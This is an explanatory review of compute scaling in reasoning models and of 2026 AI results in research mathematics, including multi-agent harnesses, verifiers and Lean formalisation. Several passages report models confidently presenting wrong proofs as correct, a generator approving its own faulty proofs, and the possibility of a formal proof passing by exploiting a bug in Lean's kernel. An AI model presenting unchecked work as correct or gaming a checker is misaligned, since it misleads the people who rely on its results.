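Training for long chains is expensive. According to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), the most advanced reasoning models take millions of GPU-hours to train. In the ByteDance experiments, one update with outputs averaging 100,000 tokens took about four hours on 256 processors. Each update used 32 attempts at each of 16 problems, or about two processor-hours per attempt. If a processor costs $2 an hour, $1 million pays for fewer than 500 updates. Zhang and colleagues call this a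 "compute wall" and turned to a harness with shorter calls because of it.

### One agent or several at the same budget

Many harnesses divide a question among several agents, each with its own instructions and text to read. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested whether this helps when every system has the same limit on thinking tokens, which are all the tokens it generates before its final answer, excluding prompts. They used FRAMES and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require linking several facts, and models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) and Gemini 2.5 families.

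The study compared a single agent with five multi-agent designs. In the sequential design, a planner splits the question into steps and agents work through them in turn. Another design gives subtasks to agents working in parallel. A third assigns roles, such as solver and sceptic. In the debate design, two agents answer and then criticise each other. In the ensemble, several agents answer independently and a judge picks one, which makes it the closest of the five to a generator-verifier system. The table shows accuracy averaged over both datasets and four models.

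| Token limit | Single agent | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 34.2% | 36.5% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 38.3% | 39.8% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

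At 100 tokens, none of the systems could reason usefully. Above that, the single agent had the highest average at every limit, but three of the five designs nearly matched it by 10,000 tokens. Splitting the budget probably explains much of the gap at low limits, since four roles sharing 1,000 tokens get only 250 each.

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical argument. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can read and M the messages that agents pass on. Because the agents produce M from C, M can't contain more information about Y than C does:

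I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M).

An ideal single agent could write the messages itself and then answer from them, so it can't do worse than the agent that receives them. This argument covers the information available to an agent but not the computation needed to use it. A mathematics problem usually contains all the information needed to determine its answer, and the difficulty is in working it out, so the inequality gives little reason to prefer one long chain for mathematics.

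The argument also assumes that the single agent makes full use of what it reads. The researchers tested this by damaging the text given to Qwen3 on MuSiQue, with a limit of 1,000 tokens. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with blanks or random words, the single agent still did better than the sequential design. At 70%, the sequential design did better, perhaps because dividing the work helped it separate useful text from noise. Deleting text or adding irrelevant sentences did not give the sequential design a clear lead.

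Under the same 1,000-token limit on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash showed fewer than 300 tokens of reasoning on average as a single agent and about twice as many in the sequential design. Gemini's visible reasoning is only an approximate measure of its thinking, but if anything the single agent did better with fewer tokens.

The two arrangements also solved partly different questions. In that test, the single agent answered 33.1% of questions correctly, and at least one of the two arrangements was right on 39.2%. A perfect selector would have added about six points, although selecting between two runs of the single agent might have given a similar gain. The experiment didn't include tools or tasks with exact checks, where a harness can help more.

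### When a longer chain stops helping

Suppose a 4,000-token attempt at a problem succeeds 10% of the time. Sixteen independent attempts then have about an 81% chance of producing at least one correct answer. A single long chain could make sixteen attempts in sequence, but its chance of reaching a correct answer falls to 58% if the first failure lowers the success rate of later attempts to 5%, and rises to 92% if the first failure raises that rate to 15%. The comparison therefore depends on whether earlier work helps or harms later attempts, and on how well each system recognises a correct answer.

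Length matters more when a solution can't fit into a short attempt. If a proof takes 20,000 tokens to work out, 4,000-token chains can't produce it, however many the harness samples. The graph problem in *Let Me Think!* and Countdown's three-step solutions showed the same contrast.

Wen and colleagues tested longer chains on two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematical benchmarks.

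| Method | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| One chain, up to 16,000 tokens | 49.2% | 67.4% |
| One chain, up to 32,000 tokens | 50.9% | 68.8% |
| One chain, up to 128,000 tokens | 49.8% | 68.9% |
| Majority vote, eight chains of up to 16,000 tokens | 60.4% | 76.4% |

Voting clearly beat a single long chain at the same maximum number of tokens. But a higher limit doesn't make a model write more, and these models could stop whenever they had an answer. The results therefore show that the models couldn't make good use of a higher limit, not that longer reasoning can't help.

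The researchers attribute the plateau to "tunnel vision", in which early choices commit a chain to a bad approach. They took the first 100 to 1,600 tokens of failed attempts at AIME 2024 problems and had the 1.5-billion-parameter model continue from there. The model reached the right answer less often as the faulty opening got longer, even with plenty of tokens left. This supports their explanation, at least in a small model.

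Forcing a model to continue can improve its accuracy, up to a point. In *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) studied models that search the web for answers. When GLM-4.5, an open Chinese model, was about to finish, the program added an instruction to keep searching. This raised its accuracy from 19% to 27% on BrowseComp, a set of questions about obscure facts. Adding the instruction too many times lowered accuracy again.

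Training can teach a model to use longer chains. As Zhang and colleagues continued reinforcement learning, accuracy rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of average output length. Teaching the model to judge solutions before teaching it to write them also raised its accuracy from 33% to 38% in one run, at about 70,000 tokens per solution.

Their harness shows how much a trained model gains from extra tokens. A single attempt solved 34% of 456 contest problems. At 160,000 tokens per problem, repeatedly judging and revising one solution reached 49%, versus 45% for writing several solutions and choosing among them. Revision levelled off at about 55% after 500,000 tokens. Running 16 of these revision sequences in parallel reached 61% but used 7.6 million tokens per problem, about fifteen times as many for the last six points.

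In these experiments, working in sequence beat working in parallel. Each revision was a new call rather than a continuation of one long chain, and it contained the previous solution and one critique without the history of earlier attempts. The outer program therefore kept the context short while preserving some information about earlier mistakes.

Training a model to work within a harness may also make it worse at working alone. A model trained on the whole cycle of writing, judging and revising scored 34% in one attempt, compared with 38% for a model that had learned to judge and write separately. With the largest harness, the first model scored about 61% and the second about 60%.

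### Models trained to branch and merge

Some researchers have trained models to run parallel branches within a single answer. In ParaThinker, built by Wen and colleagues, each branch begins with its own trained marker and can read the question and its own reasoning, but not the other branches. A learned vector attached to each branch's tokens helps the model tell the branches apart. The model then reads all the branches to write a summary, reusing their caches instead of processing the text again.

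Wen and colleagues trained the system on about 6,200 problems with six solutions each. With eight branches, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 63.2% and the 7-billion-parameter model 77.0%, compared with 60.4% and 76.4% for majority voting, so the larger model gained little. Unlike a vote, a summary could also be used for proofs or essays, where answers can't be counted, but the researchers tested only mathematics.

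ParaThinker moves part of the harness into the software that runs the model. That software starts a fixed number of branches and stops them all as soon as one finishes. On AIME 2024, the smaller model scored 48.1% with eight branches under this rule, compared with 42.5% when the software waited for all of them. Sampling with an external harness still helped. With four branches, the same model scored 43.3% alone and 66.7% when a harness took a vote among 16 complete runs.

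In *Parallel-R1*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) let the model decide when to branch. To get examples of the branching format, they prompted a model, which wrote valid ones for about 84% of GSM8K's easy problems but for none in a harder set. They therefore taught the format on GSM8K and used reinforcement learning on harder problems. Rewarding only correct answers might make the model abandon branching, so they alternated that reward with one that also encouraged branches.

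A model trained to use parallel branches reportedly achieved 8.4% higher accuracy than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Early in training, the model used branches to explore different approaches, and later it used them to check an answer in several ways. Using branching as a temporary phase of training also led to better results later. Branching may therefore help partly by adding variety to training, rather than through parallel work on each new question.

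Parallel branches are often nearly the same. Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity*, reproduced Parallel-R1 and had GPT-5-mini compare 1,156 pairs of branches. It gave 61.8% of the pairs a similarity score of at least 0.9 out of 1. Training rewards whichever approach most reliably produces the right answer, and the reward does not penalize using the same approach in every branch.

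Qian and colleagues added a small reward for branches that begin with different tokens. This is a crude measure of variety, since two branches can start differently and then follow the same plan. Average accuracy on four mathematical benchmarks rose from 49.3% to 51.3%, compared with 48.6% for ordinary reinforcement learning. With 256 samples per problem on AIME 2025, coverage was 56.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning, 50.9% for Parallel-R1 and 57.0% with the new reward. The new reward mostly restored variety that the earlier branching method had lost. In a single run, using four branches instead of two slightly lowered accuracy.

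*OPE* (2026) tackles the same problem by having the model outline a different approach for each branch before following it. The gains were largest on the hardest tasks. Branches can also waste effort by rediscovering one another's results. In *Share More, Search Less*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a harness that regularly extracts intermediate findings from every branch, removes duplicates and shares the rest with all of them.

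This improved accuracy for a given waiting time on competition problems. On one contest's problems, individual branches were right 58.4% of the time when they first worked alone for a while, but 53.1% when sharing began as early as possible, probably because sharing too soon leads the branches towards the same ideas. With this harness, parallel branches can build on earlier work, which is one of the main advantages of a long chain, but an outer program has to manage what they read.

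### Combining attempts instead of choosing one

Voting and best-of-N can return only an answer that some attempt has reached. A model that reads several attempts could in principle combine the correct first half of one with the correct second half of another. *HeavySkill* (2026) describes a simple version of this, in which a model reads independent attempts and reasons again before answering.

Small models can struggle with long inputs. When Wen and colleagues had the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model read eight earlier chains and write a final answer, its average accuracy was 35.7%, compared with 49.2% with a single chain. They attribute the drop to the length of the combined text.

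*Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by turning the attempts into training data. For each question, the system updates a small set of added weights, called an adapter, a few times so that the model better predicts the text of the attempts. The adapted model then answers from the question alone. The researchers had already trained the adapter's starting weights on about 12,800 mathematics problems so that these brief updates would lead to good final answers.

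They tested the method on questions where at most three of eight attempts were correct. A 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 35.4% on three benchmarks with the method, while majority voting reached 22.6% with 1.5 times as much computation. Choosing such questions puts voting at a severe disadvantage, so the gap is weak evidence of how the two would compare in ordinary use. The updates and the final answer added about 50% to the computation needed to sample the eight attempts.

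The method could also produce correct answers when all eight attempts were wrong. In those cases, though, a single chain of up to 16,000 tokens that didn't use the attempts scored nearly five points higher on average, for both model sizes tested. When a few attempts were right, the adapted models beat the single chain by 7 and 10 points. The clearest benefit therefore came from using correct attempts that would have lost a vote.

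Wu and colleagues also checked whether models that combine attempts follow the reasoning or just count the answers. They took groups in which most attempts were right and swapped the final answers so most were wrong, leaving the reasoning unchanged. A model trained with reinforcement learning to read and combine attempts lost up to 64 points, so it had mostly been counting answers. The test-time training method lost 5 to 17 points.

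### When checking costs less than finding

A BrowseComp question might ask for a video game released in 1992 and give several obscure facts about other games in its series. Finding the game can take a long search, but checking a candidate only requires looking up whether it fits each fact. Zeng and colleagues measured this difference by counting how often models called a web-search tool. The same model did both jobs, with a different prompt for checking.

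| Average calls to find / check an answer | GLM-4.5 | K2 | Qwen3-2507 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 75.3 / 18.0 | 27.8 / 11.2 | 32.4 / 11.3 |
| BrowseComp-zh (Chinese) | 48.3 / 9.0 | 38.2 / 6.3 | 18.8 / 9.7 |
| GAIA (general tasks) | 17.4 / 10.6 | 6.2 / 5.8 | 9.7 / 7.9 |

When finding an answer took much longer than checking one, using extra calls for checks was efficient. A vote among eight of GLM-4.5's answers was right on 35.7% of BrowseComp questions. Using about 100 more calls to check those answers, and weighting the vote by the results, raised this to 45%. Using about 560 more calls to search for further answers raised it to only 40.8%. The pattern was the same for K2. The sample had 100 questions, so a difference of four points for one model is weak evidence by itself.

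On a fourth benchmark, checking an answer was almost as hard as finding one, and no verifier was used. Whether checking takes less compute than finding therefore depends on the task, and even when it does, the check still has to be accurate. GLM-4.5 found the right answer at least once in 32 attempts on 67% of BrowseComp questions, but the best complete system using it returned the right answer on 54%.

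The highest score, 69% on BrowseComp, came from combining two different models. Tongyi DeepResearch, a model trained for web research, generated the answers, and GLM-4.5 checked them because Tongyi DeepResearch was poor at judging answers. One attempt by Tongyi DeepResearch alone scored 43%.

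## Research mathematics in 2026: single agents and agent teams

Most of the comparisons so far used problems with known answers. In 2026 AI systems began to solve problems that had been open for decades, and OpenAI obtained hundreds of results mainly by giving one prompt to one agent. Those results are the strongest evidence so far that a single model can do without a generator-verifier system. But several of the year's best-known results came from large groups of agents or from long collaborations with a mathematician, and the developers have disclosed only part of their methods.

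### First Proof

In February 2026 a group of mathematicians set a challenge called First Proof, which gave AI systems a week to prove ten research-level results that the group had already proved. Because they fixed the list in advance, anyone could count the failures, which is impossible when a developer publishes only its successes. Howlett (2026) covered the outcome in *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*.

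Public models failed to distinguish their correct proofs from their incorrect ones. According to The Sociable, the First Proof team tested systems including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, which confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two held up under expert review.

OpenAI entered an internal model that was still in training. The model first solved problems 9 and 10, then problem 6, and two days later problem 4. OpenAI judged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that at least five of its ten proofs were probably correct. It had also believed its proof of problem 2, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

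OpenAI's staff did much of what a harness would otherwise do. They sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising earlier, and asked it to expand or clarify parts of proofs after experts had commented. They passed proofs back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for verification and style. For some problems, they made a few attempts and picked the best one themselves. OpenAI acknowledged that this was not a properly controlled evaluation. The five proofs are evidence of what the model could find with help, and the mistake on problem 2 shows that people and a second model can both accept a wrong proof.

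### Ten results for about $2,000

In May an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. By August the company had ten more results, including new limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space and the construction of a non-sofic group, which settled a central question in group theory. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* attributes the mathematical arguments entirely to an internal version of its Astra model. People then used the same model to turn the arguments into manuscripts.

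OpenAI said "the total number of tokens needed to find solutions to these problems" cost roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) read this as up to $2,000 per problem. The words "total" and "these problems" better fit a combined cost for all ten, or about $200 per problem on average, but OpenAI did not specify.

Under either reading, the figure seems to cover only the successful searches. Willison pointed out that OpenAI hadn't reported how many other problems it had tried without success. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, repeated a rumour that the company had tried about 500 problems. If that was true and each attempt cost $200, OpenAI would have spent $100,000, or $10,000 per solution. The rumour has no named source, so the calculation mainly illustrates how much unreported failures could raise the cost per solution.

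### Hundreds of results from single prompts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI considered 63% of the problems fully solved and had settled special cases of another 27%. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which are often easier to check than general proofs.

OpenAI said that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company added that the average result took as much compute as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly convert this into 1 to 20 million tokens, costing $100 to $1,000.

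These figures are strong evidence that the problems didn't each need a huge search, but they don't establish that the model solved each one in a single chain of reasoning. OpenAI gave the compute as an equivalent amount of ChatGPT Pro use, which describes the total but not how the system divided it. Three hours' worth could be one long chain or, as with Google's Deep Think, several parallel ones.

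The most striking result in the release concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros (the points where it equals zero) determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis puts all the nontrivial zeros on the line where the real part is 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none have a real part above 7/8, whereas mathematicians had previously excluded only a thin, narrowing region. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI did not use its standard procedure for this result, and they infer that it took far more than three hours of compute.

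### How OpenAI sorted 4,000 attempts

According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to the model, so it published results on roughly 9% of them. The three-hour average is for the published results. If the failed attempts took as long, the whole project used about 12,000 hours, or 32 hours per published result. For someone who needs one particular problem solved, the chance of success would also be about 9%, or higher if the problem is easier than OpenAI's and lower if it is harder.

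Sorting the attempts must have been hard, because failures far outnumbered successes. A filter that accepted 90% of the valid results and 5% of the failures would have produced a list that was about 36% wrong. To cut that share to 1%, it could have accepted only about one failure in 1,100. OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days, and 14 others needed repairs, so either the actual filter was very strict or many errors were still undiscovered.

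Some of this filtering may have taken place inside the model. An agent that admits it has failed doesn't need an outside verifier to reject its work, and DeepSeek had already trained a model to admit flaws in its proofs. How much the model filtered depends on how many of the roughly 3,600 failures ended in a false proof that it presented as correct. If only a handful did, the model did most of the verification itself, but if a thousand did, something outside the model did it. The first case would be a large change since February, when public models offered ten proofs and only two were right. OpenAI's announcement includes neither this number nor the procedure used to choose what to publish.

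### One prompt that sets up a team

A single prompt can describe a generator-verifier system. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved a 50-year-old conjecture in graph theory, and OpenAI published the prompt, which instructed the model to delegate work to up to 64 parallel agents. The Decoder reports that the prompt kept most of them from knowing which approach looked most promising, so that they would not all follow the same idea. Other, adversarial agents checked every candidate proof against a list of typical errors. The model could answer only after a complete proof had passed.

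The single model set up the separate roles, parallel attempts and final check that a programmer would otherwise have written into a harness for this problem. "One prompt" is therefore weaker evidence for internalised search than it sounds, although OpenAI also specifies a single agent in its description of the October results.

It is unclear whether the adversarial agents were responsible for the success. In Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland says most of the prompt was meant to get the model to put in enough effort. The prompt told the model to work for at least eight hours before considering giving up, and the model finished in one. A run with the same demand for effort but no adversarial agents would have distinguished between the two explanations.

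Google's research agent Aletheia instead has fixed roles for writing a solution in ordinary language, verifying it and revising it, and it repeats this cycle. It runs on an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think and uses tools heavily. Its results include a research paper, produced without human intervention, that calculates certain constants in arithmetic geometry.

The argument for a separate verification step is that by the end of a long chain of reasoning, a model's context contains thousands of tokens supporting its conclusion, including the reasoning that made a false step look convincing. A fresh call can check the finished proof without seeing that reasoning. This fits DeepSeek's experience with a generator that approved its own faulty proofs, though a fresh call to the same model can still repeat errors that come from its weights. We can't tell from Aletheia's successes how much the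 separation contributes, because a stronger base model and better tools would also have helped.

### Sixty subagents on the zeta function

In August, Anthropic described in unusual detail how an unreleased version of Claude had improved a lower bound concerning the zeta function. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line, where the Riemann hypothesis places all of them. Claude raised this bound to 67.2%.

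Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, had asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis itself. Claude generated and tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When Sumner told it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which are copies of the model working on parts of a task in separate contexts. The subagents ran 2,400 commands, wrote hundreds of Python scripts, made thousands of numerical checks against known zeros, and refereed one another's work. Sumner mostly sent encouragement such as "keep going".

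After Claude found the new bound, it had subagents review the proof, look for counterexamples and prove the result again from scratch. It also had them download 54 papers to check that nobody had already published the result. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians then studied the proof, and two outside experts examined the paper.

The system therefore had several imperfect verifiers. A numerical check can show that a formula is false but can't prove it. A subagent that proves the result again without seeing the original argument gives better evidence than one that rereads the argument, because it's less likely to repeat the same mistake. But all the subagents were versions of Claude and could share a misconception, which is a reason to value the human review.

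The team may not be the reason the second session succeeded where the first failed. The second session also went much deeper, and Anthropic believes that the encouragement helped Claude overcome its initial doubt that it could make progress. With only one run of each kind, chance could also explain the difference.

The two sessions used 31 million output tokens in total, only about one and a half times the upper end of the range that Leech and colleagues estimate for an average October result by a single agent. So a team doesn't have to use vastly more computation than a single agent, and a budget of 20 million tokens doesn't by itself rule out a team. OpenAI's description, not the token count, identifies the October results as the work of single agents.

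### Ten thousand agents on Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids. The question of whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down is about 90 years old and is one of the $1 million Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof by an internal system that the equations can develop a singularity, a point of breakdown, in finite time.

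TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that the search used 10,000 agents over 88 hours. OpenAI estimated the compute cost in the millions of dollars, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026). That is thousands of times the estimated price of an average October result.

A group that large could help just by raising coverage. If each agent had a 0.03% chance of finding the proof alone, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one of ten thousand would find it, even if they exchanged no messages. The agents may instead have divided the proof into parts or built on one another's partial results, which independent sampling can't do. The number of agents isn't enough to determine which happened.

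Another difficulty is that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge were working on the same problem and had used OpenAI's Codex on their drafts. ClawBeat reports that Buckmaster questioned whether those drafts could have helped train the model, and that OpenAI did not explicitly rule this out. If the drafts did help train it, the agents would have started with some of the ideas they seemed to have found.

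OpenAI nearly had the materials for a fair comparison between single agents and agent teams. Its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, dated 21 September, credits one model, in training since 28 August, with both the Navier–Stokes proof and more than 100 other results. The October announcement links its results to the same internal model, which had probably improved by then. So one model, or successive versions of it, worked in a huge group on one problem and mostly alone on thousands of others.

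But the two arrangements worked on different problems. A developer naturally uses its largest budget on the hardest and most famous question, so the group's success there doesn't mean that a single agent would have failed with the same compute. It's also unknown whether small teams would have solved more than 372 of the 4,000 problems. OpenAI could find out by giving a random sample of the failures to teams and to single agents, with equal numbers of operations. Repeating the test with the team's checking agents removed and their compute given to the other agents would measure what the verifier adds. None of the developers has reported such a test for the results described here.

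### Lean during the search and after it

Nearly all of these projects used Lean, the formal proof checker, but most of them used it after the search had ended.

| Result | When Lean came in |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's ten results | After the model had found the arguments and people had prepared manuscripts |
| Anthropic's bound on zeta zeros | After the discovery, while mathematicians studied the proof |
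| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof | For 17 hours after the 88-hour search |
| OpenAI's October results | Complete for 42% by 10 October, with more to follow |
| Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | Throughout |

The Navier–Stokes timing comes from *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* (Cole, 2026). In the first four cases, the published accounts don't describe Lean as guiding the search. The models found these proofs using their own judgement, numerical checks or other agents, and Lean then showed whether people could trust the proofs. This is evidence for learned verification. But a developer can quietly drop or repair a result that fails to formalise, so a late check can also improve the published record.

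Lean can help organize a proof while it is being written, as it did for Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem was proved in the 1990s, and Claude's task was to write a proof that a computer could check. The work took 11 days and, Anthropic reports, produced 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia University, describes the project's platform, Prove2Me, which arranges theorem statements in a tree linked by Lean proofs so that many agents can work on different branches at once.

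An exact verifier makes such a division of labour safe. If each of 29,500 theorems had an independent 99.99% chance of being correct, the chance that all were correct would be only about 5%. At 99.9% each, it would be practically zero. Lean checks every piece before other agents build on it, so errors don't accumulate in this way. Not every part of the October release had this protection. OpenAI's 62-page proof about Hilbert's tenth problem for rational numbers relied on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed by 10 October.

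A proof can also pass a formal check without establishing the intended theorem. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asks about any proof an AI has written in Lean: whether the formal statement matches the one in ordinary language, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the theorem as stated, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that accepts or rejects each step. Software can handle most of this, but someone has to read the formal statement and decide whether it means what mathematicians intended. By mid-November, nobody had run the relevant tests on many of OpenAI's October results.

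Even a correct formal proof may leave the written proof unchecked. Torres reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compared the written and formal versions of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and found that they don't correspond. When a model translates an argument into Lean, it can repair or replace a faulty step. The theorem is then proved, but the written argument that the search produced may still contain the fault.

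### How the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came about

On 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis and a generalisation of it. They released 17 million lines of Lean code and no paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The next day the communities that maintain Lean and its main library confirmed the proof. Two tools verified that the code proves the library's existing statement of the hypothesis. Several independently written checkers accepted every step, so a bug in one checker could not have let an error through.

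The proof came out of a long collaboration, according to Alpöge's account, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Alpöge had the idea of combining two quite different methods that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the right comparable situation for the real problem. He says Claude "far outpaced" him from there. Part of the argument chains together theta lifts, a standard construction, and Claude proposed making the chain √X steps long for primes up to size X. Alpöge expected this choice to astonish other mathematicians.

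Alpöge's timeline of the advances runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced one of its results, to 16 November. According to Torres's summary, Quanta Magazine contrasts Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with the single prompts behind most of OpenAI's October results. Alpöge chose the direction and could recognise a promising idea long before there was a proof to check. DeepSeek's tree search had failed because it lacked a model that could judge unfinished work in this way.

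Alpöge's account leaves open how many agents Claude used, how many approaches failed and whether Claude could have found the combination of methods by itself. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) adds that Alpöge did not disclose how much of Anthropic's computing infrastructure the work used.

On the day of the announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a rival proof by Alessandro Masullo. The 940-page draft was written without AI, and a mathematician had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours, several people had written to Vakil about problems they had found in it with the help of different AI models.
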